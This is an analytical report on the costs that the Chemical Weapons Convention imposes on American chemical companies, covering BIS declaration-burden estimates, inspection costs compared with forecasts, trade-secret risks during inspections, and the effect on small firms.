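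|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 (forecast) | 2,201 respondents expected | 11,656 | 23,053 | 34,709 |
| 2009 | 745 | 3,930 | 12,117 | 16,047 |
| 2012 | 710 | 3,850 | 10,963 | 14,813 |
| 2015 | 742 | 4,036 | 8,078 | 12,114 |
| 2018 | 654 | 3,700 | 12,117 | 15,817 |
| 2025 filing | 654 | 3,698 | 12,117 | 15,815 |

From 2009 onwards, the declaration hours include 85 hours for answering an estimated 50 requests from BIS for further information.

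The hours for declarations fell by 68 per cent, from the forecast of 11,656 to 3,698 in 2025. Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer forms, because BIS has barely changed its estimate of how long each one takes. The 2025 total of 15,815 hours is higher than the forecast because it also includes 12,117 hours for 21 inspections, at 577 hours each, while the forecast covers only declarations.

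Since 2009, the total hours have depended mainly on how many sites the OPCW inspected. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's request for the 2010 renewal, *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, the total rose because inspections had increased from 11 a year to 21, even though companies were submitting fewer forms. The same thing happened between 2015 and 2018. Inspections rose from 14 in the 2016 edition of the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* to 21 in the bureau's 2019 request, so the total rose by 3,703 hours even though the hours for declarations fell by 336.

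The short public notices of these requests can contain outdated figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review* (2019) listed 779 respondents and 14,813 hours, but those figures were for 2012, and the bureau had already used them in its 2013 request. The full 2019 request listed newer figures of 704 responses and 15,817 hours.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) announced 725 "respondents". According to the full request, these were 675 submissions BIS had received and 50 requests for information it expected to make. But the request's table lists only 654 forms, and the other 21 "submissions" are inspections. The number of forms of each of the seven types is exactly the same as in 2018, so BIS probably carried the old counts forward. If so, its latest real count is the one for 2018.

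The 2025 notice lists the cost to the public as $0, directly below the 15,815 hours. That figure excludes the value of staff time, which BIS reports separately from other costs on the government's questionnaire. BIS valued the staff time at $893,863 (2025), most of it for inspections. In earlier requests, it also counted the office space companies needed for filing cabinets, which it put at $71,808 a year for all companies combined (2019). By 2025 it assumed that companies kept their records electronically, so it dropped this cost and had no other costs to report.

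At the same hourly rate of $56.52, the declarations alone cost companies about $209,000 (2025). The forecast was $377,654 (1999), including 20 per cent for overheads. BIS no longer adds overheads to companies' time, although it still adds them to its own staff's time. With the same 20 per cent added, the 2025 figure would be about $251,000, a third below the forecast before adjusting for inflation. BIS expected to spend $424,221 (2025) processing the declarations, more than it estimates companies spend preparing them.

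### Counting forms rather than firms

BIS calculated the 3,698 hours by multiplying the number of forms of each type by a standard time per form. The 2025 edition of the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* gives both numbers for each type.

| Type of form or request | Hours each | Number | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 2 | 21 |
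| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 64 | 762 |
| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 86 | 215 |
| UDOC, full declaration | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 |
| UDOC, one-page "No Changes" form | 5.1 | 129 | 658 |
| UDOC, notice of a "Change in Inspection Status" | 5.1 | 6 | 31 |
| Advance notice of a Schedule 1 import or export | 0.17 | 4 | 2 |
| Request for further information | 1.7 | 50 (estimate) | 85 |
| Total | | 704 | 3,698 |

The four advance notices should take less than one hour in total, but BIS rounded this up to two hours. The two Schedule 1 forms came from trading companies.

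There are fewer firms than forms because one plant site can file several. For example, a site that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol and 300 tonnes of acetone a year could file a Schedule 2 declaration for the past year, another for the coming year, and a UDOC declaration. Any correction would add a fourth form. If BIS then asked the site for more information and the OPCW inspected it, the site could account for at least five of the 725 "respondents" in the 2025 notice.

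UDOC forms are a better guide to the number of sites because each site normally declares once a year. For 2005, BIS counted 550 UDOC declarations and 554 declared sites. The latest table has 492 UDOC declarations, including those on the "No Changes" form, which suggests nearly 500 UDOC sites. The numbers for Schedules 2 and 3 are harder to convert into site counts because they mix past-year declarations with forecasts, corrections, and reports from companies that only trade the chemicals. BIS does not say how many separate companies filed.

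### A field test with nine companies

The standard times come from a field test the government ran with nine companies before the regulations took effect. Four of them tried the UDOC form, which took an average of 5.3 hours, and two tried the Schedule 3 form, which took 2.5 hours. The government has used these times ever since.

The hours for Schedules 1 and 2 are estimates based on page counts, not direct measurements. Dividing the 5.3 hours for a UDOC declaration by the form's four pages gives 1.325 hours per page. At that rate, the eight-page Schedule 1 declaration takes 10.6 hours. The 11.9 hours for Schedule 2 correspond to nine pages.

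About 92 per cent of the declaration hours in 2025 are based on four companies' experience with one form. UDOC forms account for 71 per cent, and the estimates based on page counts for the other 21 per cent.

The field test gives good reason to doubt the page-count method. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) lists three main forms for a Schedule 3 declaration and two for a UDOC declaration, plus a certification page for each. Yet in the field test the Schedule 3 declaration took less than half as long as the UDOC one. This is probably because a UDOC site has to add up its output of many different chemicals, while a Schedule 3 site may only have to look up one. If so, the number of pages is a poor measure of the amount of work. A Schedule 2 site must check production, processing and consumption at each plant over three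 years, which could easily take more than 11.9 hours.

The page count is also uncertain, because in later requests BIS describes the full UDOC declaration as three pages long. Dividing by three instead of four would raise the estimate for a Schedule 2 declaration from 11.9 hours to 15.9.

The standard times could also be too high. In 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) expected the cost to fall each year as companies got used to the forms and to new software. BIS never reduced the times to reflect this, so its estimate uses the same hours for a company's twentieth declaration as for its first.

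BIS invited public comments before its 2010, 2016, 2019 and 2025 renewals, and received none each time. The lack of comments is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since few plant managers read the Federal Register. But a company that was spending hundreds of hours on a form officially estimated to take five would have had reason to complain, and so would its trade association.

The cost would be modest even if the estimates were far too low. If the true times were five times those derived from the four UDOC companies, declarations would take about 17,300 hours a year. At BIS's hourly rate, that would cost American industry about $977,000 (2025), and a single UDOC declaration would cost about $1,500 (2025). The two small UDOC producers that Helms cited had expected to spend at least that much, in 1997 dollars.

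### Why the short form saves twelve minutes

If a plant site makes acetone and three other organic chemicals, the employee completing its UDOC declaration has to find the production records for all four, leave out anything exempt, add up the rest, and work out which production range the total falls into. The employee also has to count the plants that made UDOCs. BIS estimates that the whole declaration takes 5.3 hours, which would cost about $300 (2025).

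If nothing has changed the next year, the site can send a one-page "No Changes" form, which BIS introduced in 2006. BIS found that a proficient typist needed 18 minutes to type the full declaration and 6 minutes to type the short form. The short form saves 12 minutes, worth about $11 (2025), and lowers the estimated time per declaration from 5.3 hours to 5.1.

The remaining time goes on gathering records, because someone has to check the year's total before the site can certify that nothing has changed. Suppose the site made 1,500 tonnes last year and declared a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It can use the short form if it makes 2,300 tonnes this year, which is in the same range, but it needs the full form if it makes 900.

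About a quarter of UDOC declarations used the short form in 2012, 2015 and 2018. Each short form saves about 12 minutes, so the 129 in the latest table saved American industry about 26 hours. The real saving may be larger, because BIS timed only the typing and assumed that gathering the records took as long as before. But a site that makes about 5,000 tonnes every year might know it is still in the same range without checking every batch.

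Online filing also cannot save much time if typing takes only 18 minutes of a 5.3-hour job, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believes that its web portal, Web-DESI, has "considerably reduced the burden". Web-DESI would help more if it could collect the figures from a company's own production software. But BIS accepts only its official forms or data entered in Web-DESI, according to its *Declaration and Report* page, so an employee probably still has to copy the figures across.

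A company needs authorisation to use Web-DESI. Otherwise, it can fill in the forms by hand or on a computer and send them by post, or email them as PDFs.

Some of the other simplifications may have saved more time by reducing confusion. Companies in the field test asked for clearer definitions and a telephone helpline, and the government provided both. It also stopped asking for each chemical's tariff code, and later removed several one-time declarations that companies had to make when the treaty first applied to them. BIS does not estimate how many hours these changes saved.

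### Leaving the inspection list early

The "Change in Inspection Status" form can spare a UDOC site an unnecessary inspection. The OPCW relies on a site's last declaration until the US government updates it, usually at the end of March. Suppose a site made 400 tonnes of acetone in 2025 but only 150 tonnes in 2026. That is below the 200-tonne threshold, so the site should not be subject to a routine inspection in 2027. But from January to March 2027, the OPCW would still have the 2025 declaration and could select the site based on it.

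To prevent this, the site can send BIS the form by 15 December 2026. The US government then tells the OPCW, generally by 30 December, that the site is no longer open to inspection. A site that still has something to declare, such as a phosphorus compound, can instead send its annual declaration early if it is certain its output will stay below the inspection threshold until the end of the year.

The form requires little more than the names of the company and site, the site's code, the year and a signature. BIS still estimates that it takes 5.1 hours, the same as the "No Changes" form, because the site has to calculate how much it produced. When BIS proposed the form, it found from the 1999 to 2005 declarations that only two to seven sites a year would have qualified. The six sites in the latest table may include some that never used the form, because BIS also counts sites that told it in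 another way that they had closed or stopped making UDOCs.

The six cases add 31 hours to the national total, slightly more than the "No Changes" form saves. But if the form prevents even one inspection, it saves companies far more time than it takes.

### The work that BIS does not count

BIS says its standard times cover collecting the information and preparing the form. It has no separate estimate for reading the rules, training employees, or finding out whether a chemical is covered. A company that asks BIS for a ruling has to supply the chemical's name, its registry number if it has one and, for a chemical not named in the schedules, its structural formula. The table does not include the time spent finding this information and writing the request.

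BIS also leaves out of the official total any form that it sends back because the company did not need to file it. Such a company may have spent as long on its declaration as any other.

Record-keeping may add to the burden. After July 2006, BIS proposed to make clear that inspectors could see records of how declared chemicals moved into, around and out of a site. It asked nine Schedule 2 facilities how long it took to prepare and maintain the records needed to show that no chemicals had been diverted. The five that replied all said they already kept such records, either for their declarations or for other internal purposes, so BIS estimated the extra burden at zero. That is plausible for companies that track valuable chemicals anyway, but the burden may have been greater for the four that did not reply.

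The total excludes some paperwork required by the treaty only because BIS counts it separately. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2018) estimated that 70 respondents would together spend 42 hours a year on additional export documents, or 36 minutes each. Adding these hours would barely change the total.

The most important omission is the time companies spend studying the rules and finding that they have nothing to declare. The forecast for 1999 included about 1,260 more UDOC producers than the number of sites that declared. If each of these companies had spent an eight-hour day finding out that it was exempt, the total would have been about 10,000 hours, nearly three times the 2025 estimate for all declarations. At 200 hours each, consistent with the "hundreds of hours, perhaps" that Kearns predicted in 1997, it would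 have been about 250,000. Companies would have done most of this work only once, although they might have to repeat some of it when they introduced a new product. BIS has no count of these companies or their hours.

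## What an inspection costs a company

Inspections account for most of the hours that BIS estimates American companies spend on the Convention. BIS assumes 577 hours for each inspection, a figure that dates from trials in the 1990s. Companies have since reported much lower costs than that figure implies.

### From the notice to the cost report

A company may have only a few days to prepare after receiving notice of an inspection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the most important preparations are checking the declaration, finding the records behind it, writing an opening briefing, and identifying confidential information. The inspectors bring a copy of the declaration, so the company has good reason to find any mistakes first.

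The company must also be able to explain where its plant site ends, because inspectors may ask to see all of it. This is simple if one firm owns everything inside the fence, but several firms may share a chemical complex. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the boundary then depends on who controls the operations, for instance by setting budgets and planning production, not necessarily on who owns the buildings. The company needs official documents to prove where the boundary lies.

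In the opening briefing, staff describe the site and suggest how the inspectors could check the declaration. BIS believes that a thorough briefing can shorten the inspection. The inspectors then go on what BIS calls the "windshield" tour of the whole site, including the laboratory, warehouse, waste treatment and medical centre.

On the tour, inspectors look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. These might include armed guards, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters or walls built to withstand an explosion. Many American plants have such things for ordinary safety reasons, so someone who knows the site has to go along and explain them. The inspectors then examine the declared plant more closely, following the process from the delivery of raw materials to the disposal of waste.

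The records check takes much more work at a Schedule 2 site than at the others. Inspectors ask for a "material balance" for the past three years and the current year to date, to confirm that none of the chemical has gone missing. A plant that starts the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, makes 12 and ships 11 should have 3 tonnes left. If it has only 2.9, staff must account for the other 100 kilograms, which may have gone to waste or stayed behind in drums. Inspectors usually also pick some batches and ask to see their paperwork.

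A UDOC or Schedule 3 site does not have to prepare a material balance. Inspectors spot-check production logs, maintenance records or utility reports to see whether output was within the declared range. They also check who owns the site and whether it declared the right product groups. Staff can usually show both with permits, tax documents and safety data sheets.

Inspectors can ask for chemical samples, but they seldom do at American sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that one of the 19 inspections it hosted in fiscal 2012 included sampling, at a Schedule 2 facility. Kathleen Bailey warned in 1997 that a cautious company would have to replace its instrument parts after sampling, but sampling is rare enough that her warning would apply to few companies.

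At the end of the inspection, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings, and company staff help the government team check them for errors. The OPCW issues its final report about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and does not give a pass or fail grade. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), BIS then writes to the company about anything it still has to do, such as amending its declaration, and sets a date for reporting its costs. The company has to total its staff time, its administrative and legal expenses, and any effect on production.

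### Estimates from trial inspections

Governments began holding trial inspections before they finished negotiating the treaty. By 1993 they had held more than 200, seven of them American, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The company said it spent 100 hours preparing, at a cost of $10,000 (1989). Industry representatives doubted that this was a good guide to real inspections, which would involve foreign inspectors and probably different procedures.

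OTA also quoted a much higher Defense Department estimate of $200,000 to $500,000 per site (1993). This was an upper bound for facilities that were especially large and complex, had extensive areas relevant to the treaty, or did secret or highly proprietary defence work. OTA thought the estimate might be too high even for these sites, because some of the preparation would be needed only once, the department had probably assumed too many staff, and companies would become more efficient with practice.

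Paul Eisman attributed a range of $10,000 to $50,000 per visit to OTA in 1997, but that range does not appear in the paper's discussion of inspection costs, so he may have taken it from somewhere else. Both ends of Kevin Kearns's range, $10,000 and $500,000, appear there. If the paper was his source, he combined the cost of one chemical plant's preparations for a trial inspection with the upper limit for a defence site.

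The official American estimate came from two later mock inspections, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a Schedule 2 facility. The Bureau of Export Administration calculated in 1999 that they had taken the companies an average of 576.33 hours, equivalent to 12 people working full-time for six days, and cost them $54,172 each. These figures included preparation, the visit and the report on costs.

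The cost works out at $94 an hour, nearly three times the rate the Bureau used for declarations. The companies may have used senior managers and lawyers, or had expenses other than staff time, but the Bureau did not publish a breakdown.

Two sites are a very small sample, and both were in the classes with the strictest inspections. The Bureau also assumed that companies would spend time on a facility agreement, which sets out how inspectors will conduct future visits to the site. It still applied the average to all 40 inspections it expected each year. It forecast that inspections would cost $2.17 million a year (1999), or 85 per cent of the $2.54 million it expected the treaty to cost industry.

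### The first seven companies

Real inspections of American companies began in May 2000. That September, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the first seven companies inspected reported spending between $6,000 and $107,000 each (Brock, 2000, *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*). GAO had not been able to audit their figures.

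Part of this range came from differences in what companies counted. The Commerce Department required only a total and had given no detailed guidance on how to calculate it. One company included everything it had spent on complying with the regulations, even preparing its first declaration and briefing executives at headquarters afterwards. Another included a practice inspection it had held before it received any notice. Others counted only what they spent between the notice and the inspectors' departure. Two companies listed only labour and travel, while others also listed conference rooms, photocopiers and delivery services.

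The companies also valued their employees' time differently. Some used actual wages and others a standard hourly rate, and one left out employee benefits. Two companies set up a special accounting code to track the costs, but another decided that this was an unnecessary expense for such a rare event.

Some companies had more expensive inspections than others. One suspended its operations for safety reasons and included an estimate of the lost business in its costs. Two hired outside lawyers, and one trained the staff who might meet the inspectors. A site with several relevant chemicals could need more preparation than a site with one. Brock did not say which company reported the $107,000 cost, so it is impossible to tell how much of it came from a more expensive inspection and how much from counting more kinds of costs.

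All the sites inspected by then made or used Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. Brock expected Schedule 3 and UDOC inspections to cost less because the treaty allows less time for them. He was more doubtful than OTA that practice would reduce costs. Schedule 1 facilities could learn from frequent inspections, but other sites might not be inspected often enough to benefit.

### What companies have reported since

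Section 309 of the 1998 Act requires the President to send Congress an annual report on inspections, giving the number of inspections, the government's cost for each and the total cost to industry. The reports do not seem to be publicly available, but BIS has quoted their figures when asking for permission to keep collecting declarations.

The table compares these reported costs with the 1999 forecast. The amounts in 2025 dollars allow for general consumer inflation and are approximate.

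| Fiscal year or source | Inspections | Average cost to the company | The same in 2025 dollars | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 forecast | 40 expected | $54,172 | $105,000 | $110,240 |
| 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $15,000 | $24,118 |
| 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $12,000 | $20,625 |
| 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $10,000 | $15,686 |
| 2025 filing | 21 | $11,928 | $12,000 | $24,731 |

The first row is a forecast, and the others come from companies that had hosted an inspection. BIS does not say which year the figures in the 2025 filing describe. The filing's counts of declarations are identical to those for 2018, so the inspection costs may also date from 2018. If so, $11,928 would be about $15,000 in 2025 dollars.

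The reported averages have stayed within a fairly narrow range, but they have some of the weaknesses that GAO found. Companies calculate the costs themselves, and nobody appears to audit their figures. BIS labelled the averages for 2009, 2012 and 2015 "labor cost", so it is unclear whether they include lawyers' fees and lost production, both of which companies are supposed to report.

An average can also obscure a very expensive inspection, but the totals limit how much any one inspection could have cost. In fiscal 2015, all 14 companies together reported $101,055, less than the highest bill among the first seven companies in 2000. In fiscal 2009, all 21 companies together reported $204,599. Sterling Chemicals had expected to spend at least $200,000 (1997) on a single inspection.

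### Why the official total is too high

BIS still uses the mock inspections to estimate companies' time. At its rate of $56.52 an hour, 577 hours would cost $32,600 (2025), almost three times the average of $11,928 that companies reported. Both figures come from the 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

That filing also contains two incompatible explanations of the 577 hours. The main text says it is the average of the hours companies reported after real inspections, but a footnote says it comes from the two mock inspections. The footnote must be right, because the mock inspections averaged 576.33 hours, which BIS rounded up. BIS also used 577 hours for 2009, 2012 and 2015, and different companies could hardly have reported exactly the same average each time.

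The reported costs suggest a much smaller number. At $56.52 an hour, $11,928 pays for about 211 hours, or 26 working days. If four employees spent two full days with the inspectors at a UDOC site, that would take 64 hours and leave nearly 150 for preparation and follow-up.

This conversion is rough because it treats the whole bill as staff time and assumes that plant employees cost as much as the federal officials whose pay BIS uses. At $30 an hour, the same bill would cover about 400 hours. Even 211 hours is as much time as BIS allows for 40 UDOC declarations, so an inspection is by far the largest single task the treaty can require of most sites.

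Replacing the assumed cost of inspections with the reported one roughly halves the official total.

| Yearly cost to American companies (2025 filing) | Official estimate | Using reported inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | $209,000 | $209,000 |
| Inspections | $685,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $894,000 | $460,000 |

The lower total is probably closer to what companies spend, although it still relies on BIS's standard times for declarations and leaves out companies that had nothing to declare.

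### How the forecasts compare

Consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1997 and 2025, so in 2025 dollars Ralph Johnson's forecast for Dixie Chemical was up to about $100,000 per inspection, and Sterling's was $400,000 to $600,000. The average company in the 2025 filing reported about an eighth of Johnson's upper figure and at most 3 per cent of Sterling's. The low end of Kearns's range, about $20,000 in 2025 dollars, was also higher than all four averages.

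Part of the difference comes from the kinds of sites inspected. The 1999 estimate used only Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities, whereas the later averages include short visits to Schedule 3 and UDOC sites. BIS does not publish costs by class, so any adjustment relies on assumptions. If five of the 21 inspections in the 2025 filing were at Schedule 2 sites, and each cost two and a half times as much as the others because it lasted five days instead of two, a Schedule 2 inspection would have cost about $22,000 and the others about $8,800.

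If all 21 inspections took place in one year, at least one was at a Schedule 2 site, because Schedule 3 and UDOC inspections are capped at 20 a year. If only one was, the same method puts the cost of that inspection at about $28,000, little more than a quarter of the 1999 estimate of $105,000 in 2025 dollars. The cheapest of the first seven inspections also cost less than that estimate, at $6,000 in 2000 (about $11,000 in 2025 dollars), even though it was in one of the two strictest classes.

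The mix of sites therefore explains some of the fall, but probably not most of it. Companies have also avoided much of the expected work on facility agreements. Member states decided in 2011 to require agreements for Schedule 2 sites only on a case-by-case basis, and by 2025 only two American facilities had one.

Practice is a less convincing explanation, at least for UDOC sites. With at most 20 inspections a year and nearly 500 declared sites, the average UDOC site would wait about 25 years between inspections. Larger sites would wait less if some of the declared sites are too small to be inspected, but the employee who hosted one inspection may still have retired before the next. BIS staff, however, attend every inspection and can pass on what they have learned, including a template for the opening briefing.

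The government also overestimated the number of inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hosted only 67 by February 2006, or about 12 a year (BIS 2006). The annual number rose to 21 in fiscal 2009, after member states changed how the OPCW selects sites. BIS then expected 22 to 25 a year, but none of its later requests lists more than 21.

The treaty costs American companies far less than the government expected, because they file fewer declarations, undergo fewer inspections and spend less on each inspection. The 1999 forecast of $2.54 million a year would be nearly $5 million in 2025 dollars, more than ten times the recomputed cost of $460,000.

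A declared site that does not know whether it will be inspected faces a small expected cost of about $500 a year (2025), which is the total reported cost of inspections divided by roughly 500 sites. Johnson's forecast and officials' figures in 1997 happened to imply the same expected cost. Inspections have been about four times as likely as those figures suggested, but each has cost about a quarter of Johnson's upper figure, before allowing for inflation.

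### What the government pays

The government spends an average of $24,731 (2025) on an inspection, about twice as much as the company does. That amount covers the escorts' salaries and travel, equipment, and the FBI agent's part in the visit. The OPCW pays its inspectors' salaries, fares and accommodation from member states' contributions.

The government's cost has also fallen well below its forecast of $110,240 (1999), which came from the same kind of mock inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the size of its escort teams, and by fiscal 2015 its average cost per inspection was $15,686. That average excludes two inspections at a commercial facility that was destroying some of Syria's chemical weapons under contract to the OPCW. Hosting those two cost the government another $23,970.

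The Commerce Department estimates that the government spends $943,572 a year (2025), including the cost of processing declarations, which is about twice the recomputed cost to industry. Some of that money pays for work companies would otherwise do themselves or buy from consultants. If a company accepts help before an inspection, BIS staff assist it with the briefing, the records and the inspection plan. The company's cost report includes only its own share of the work.

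## Trade secrets and small firms

An American company has to report the cost of an inspection within 90 days, usually long before it could know whether a competitor had learned anything from the visit. The reported costs therefore leave out the loss that Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared most in 1997. An average cost also doesn't show how the burden varies with company size, since $12,000 matters more to a firm of 200 people than to Dow.

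### What an inspector could learn from a reactor

Johnson's argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee depended on the difference between two kinds of chemical business. A commodity producer makes a single product, such as ethylene, continuously in a plant built for it. Competitors can license the process or buy it from an engineering company, and can find the operating conditions in published literature. Commodity producers compete on plant size, location, how fully they use their plants, and what they pay for raw materials. An inspector who noted the temperature of an ethylene plant would therefore learn little that competitors couldn't already buy or look up.

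Dixie made specialty chemicals. Annual production of a specialty chemical ranges from a few thousand to a few million pounds, and a firm usually makes several in turn in the same equipment. The firm develops each process itself and licenses it only if it plans to give up that product. Johnson called this process know-how the core of a specialty producer's competitive position.

He said that an inspector watching one of Dixie's reactors would learn the product's ingredients, catalyst, temperature, pressure, reaction time and purification method. A competitor with this information could skip much of the development work, and Dixie could never make the information secret again. Patents would not solve the problem because, according to OTA, many improvements to a process are too minor to patent, a published patent can help a rival design something similar, and American firms often found patents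 hard to enforce abroad.

A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, gave Johnson's argument some support. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and was told to collect as much proprietary information as he could. He learned enough from looking at the equipment and reading plant records to save a competitor significant time and money. But he had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties, and less supervision than the rest of the team.

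A real inspector at Dixie would have had an escort and 24 hours in which to check a declaration. Johnson also spoke only of the product in the reactor at the time. A batch plant with 120 hours' notice might be able to finish a sensitive product early or postpone it, although it could lose some production by changing the schedule. His list was therefore closer to the most an inspector could learn than to what a typical inspector would learn.

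### Samples from outside the building

Kathleen Bailey's evidence suggested that rescheduling a batch might not be enough to protect trade secrets. She quoted a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at her laboratory, about mock inspections the US government had held. In one, inspectors took soil and water samples from within a few metres of buildings where a plant made rocket propellant. Chemists could tell from the samples what the plant made, and they identified some key ingredients of classified formulas, but not the exact recipes.

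The propellant results required a combination of methods, many of which would not be used in an inspection under the Convention. McGuire's results from two ordinary chemical plants are more relevant. At one, chemists could detect a product at least three weeks after the plant had stopped making it. At the other, they found the product, the intermediate compounds formed in making it, and the reducing agents used in soil and water from outside the buildings. The chemists used a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components. OPCW inspectors also use this instrument.

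The treaty's negotiators tried to limit this risk. The instrument checks a sample against a library of relevant chemicals, and samples stay on site unless the analysis there leaves a question open. But OTA noted that an analyst often has to look at the full results to judge a doubtful match, which could reveal the company's other chemicals. Bailey added that a dishonest inspector could ignore the rules by wiping a surface with a handkerchief or collecting air in a vial disguised as a ballpoint pen. William Reinsch replied that the government would control where inspectors went, but this would not help if they could find what they wanted in the soil outside.

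However, Bailey was mainly describing challenge inspections. James Schlesinger, another former defence secretary, had also warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that such inspections would expose American companies to unprecedented industrial espionage. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and inspectors rarely take samples on routine visits to American sites. The remaining danger is that a corrupt inspector could take samples secretly, despite the government escorts watching.

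To steal trade secrets through an inspector, a competitor would need to get someone who knew what to look for assigned to the right plant. OTA thought that bribing or blackmailing an employee would almost certainly be easier, and concluded that inspections would add only marginally to the espionage the industry already faced.

In a 1992 survey that OTA cited, eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded reported attempts to steal proprietary information, 21 in all. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of these incidents. The companies estimated the cost of only six, which came to $86.25 million, or about $14 million each. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed responded, and victims may have been more likely to do so. The survey predates the treaty's inspections, so none of these losses resulted from them.

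### Legal protection and covered pipes

Supporters of the treaty had once expected to lose some secrets because of it. Will Carpenter of Monsanto said in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses" of confidential information. Frederick Webber told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Carpenter had spoken before the negotiators agreed on the protections, and that Carpenter now strongly supported the treaty.

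The treaty forbids inspectors to disclose confidential information, and they sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave the OPCW. According to Brock, the OPCW can lift an inspector's immunity after a serious breach, exposing the inspector to criminal or civil penalties. A country can also reject individual inspectors, and by 2000 the United States had barred Cubans and Iranians from inspecting American sites. The U.S. Code exempts confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor cannot obtain it through a records request.

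These rules would be hard to enforce against a careful thief. The first sign of a theft might be a foreign rival selling the same product at a lower price months later, and the victim would have to prove where the rival got the process. Lifting an inspector's immunity achieves little unless a government willing to prosecute has the inspector in custody. The treaty offers no compensation and shields the OPCW from lawsuits, so a firm's chance of recovering its losses depends on national law.

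Firms therefore have good reason to hide their secrets before inspectors arrive. Reinsch told the 1997 hearing that officials would negotiate a facility agreement for Dixie that kept inspectors away from anything Johnson did not want them to see. Almost no American facilities now have such an agreement, so most firms have to make arrangements with their escorts for each visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises them to plan a tour route that avoids sensitive areas. Documents stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise.

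Brock described how the first companies protected their trade secrets during inspections. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a storeroom because their labels might have revealed a process. Another covered sections of pipe marked with the names of chemicals, and a third covered its procedure manuals. One made sure the control-room screens showed nothing sensitive before it let the inspectors in. Some prepared summary sheets of production data because the original records would have revealed too much.

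Most of these measures are cheap. OTA warned that companies might spend too much by building covers for equipment when they could put tape over a gauge or turn an object round. Summary sheets take longer because someone has to prepare them and be ready to show that they match the originals. Covering a control panel can also interfere with production. Nobody appears to have published a separate cost for these precautions, but if companies included it in their inspection bills, the average of about $12,000 already covers it.

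A company cannot hide everything, because it still has to convince inspectors that its declaration is accurate and that it makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. This is easier for a UDOC site than for a Schedule 2 site, because inspectors examine fewer of its records. The UDOC form, which does not name a site's products, also reveals very little about a firm like Dixie.

### Whether any secrets have leaked

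Officials at the first seven companies inspected told GAO they believed they had protected their confidential information. They also reported no bad publicity, although one industry official had feared a headline about a company failing a chemical weapons inspection.

This is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Brock testified only four months after the first inspection, so competitors had little time to use anything they had learned. The companies also might not have noticed a successful theft. All seven were Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites and had stricter inspections than a UDOC firm would, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring. But they may have had fewer secret processes than a specialty producer.

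No confirmed leak of an inspected company's trade secrets appears to be public. The OPCW has a commission to settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. Both OPCW (2016) and OPCW (2018) describe its members practising on simulated cases, so they may have had few real ones. However, the commission handles disputes between member states, or between a state and the OPCW, so a company would first have to persuade its government to complain.

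OPCW staff have leaked other confidential information. Reuters reported on an investigation into leaks about an April 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and found that two former officials had given highly protected information to people who had no need to know it, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. Both were inspectors who had signed secrecy agreements (OPCW 2020). The leaks concerned a politically contested investigation rather than a company's processes, so they are weak evidence of how often inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they show that a secrecy agreement cannot stop an inspector who is determined to break it.

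The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, had a longer record when the Convention opened for signature. According to OTA, no member state or plant operator had ever complained that the agency had compromised a trade secret. This record is encouraging, but the agency inspected a much narrower industry, and OTA quoted a view that the chemical market was more competitive.

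### Whether small firms pay more

Rumsfeld argued that large companies get along well with governments because they have staff and Washington representatives to deal with them. Smaller companies lack such staff, so he thought regulation protected large firms from competition.

Many of the Convention's compliance costs are about the same for a small site as for a large one. Someone has to read the rules, fill in the form, prepare the briefing and accompany the inspectors. A corporation with ten sites can train one specialist to do this for all of them, but a firm with one site cannot spread the cost. OTA expected the reporting rules to add only marginally to the paperwork of larger firms but to be "proportionately more onerous" for smaller ones. BIS accepts that small firms in particular lose profitable working time during an inspection.

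Other parts of the burden grow with the size or complexity of the business. A site with more products has more records to add up, and a company with more sites files more forms and can expect more inspections. The free help that BIS offers before an inspection also narrows the gap between small and large firms, because it most helps companies without their own specialist.

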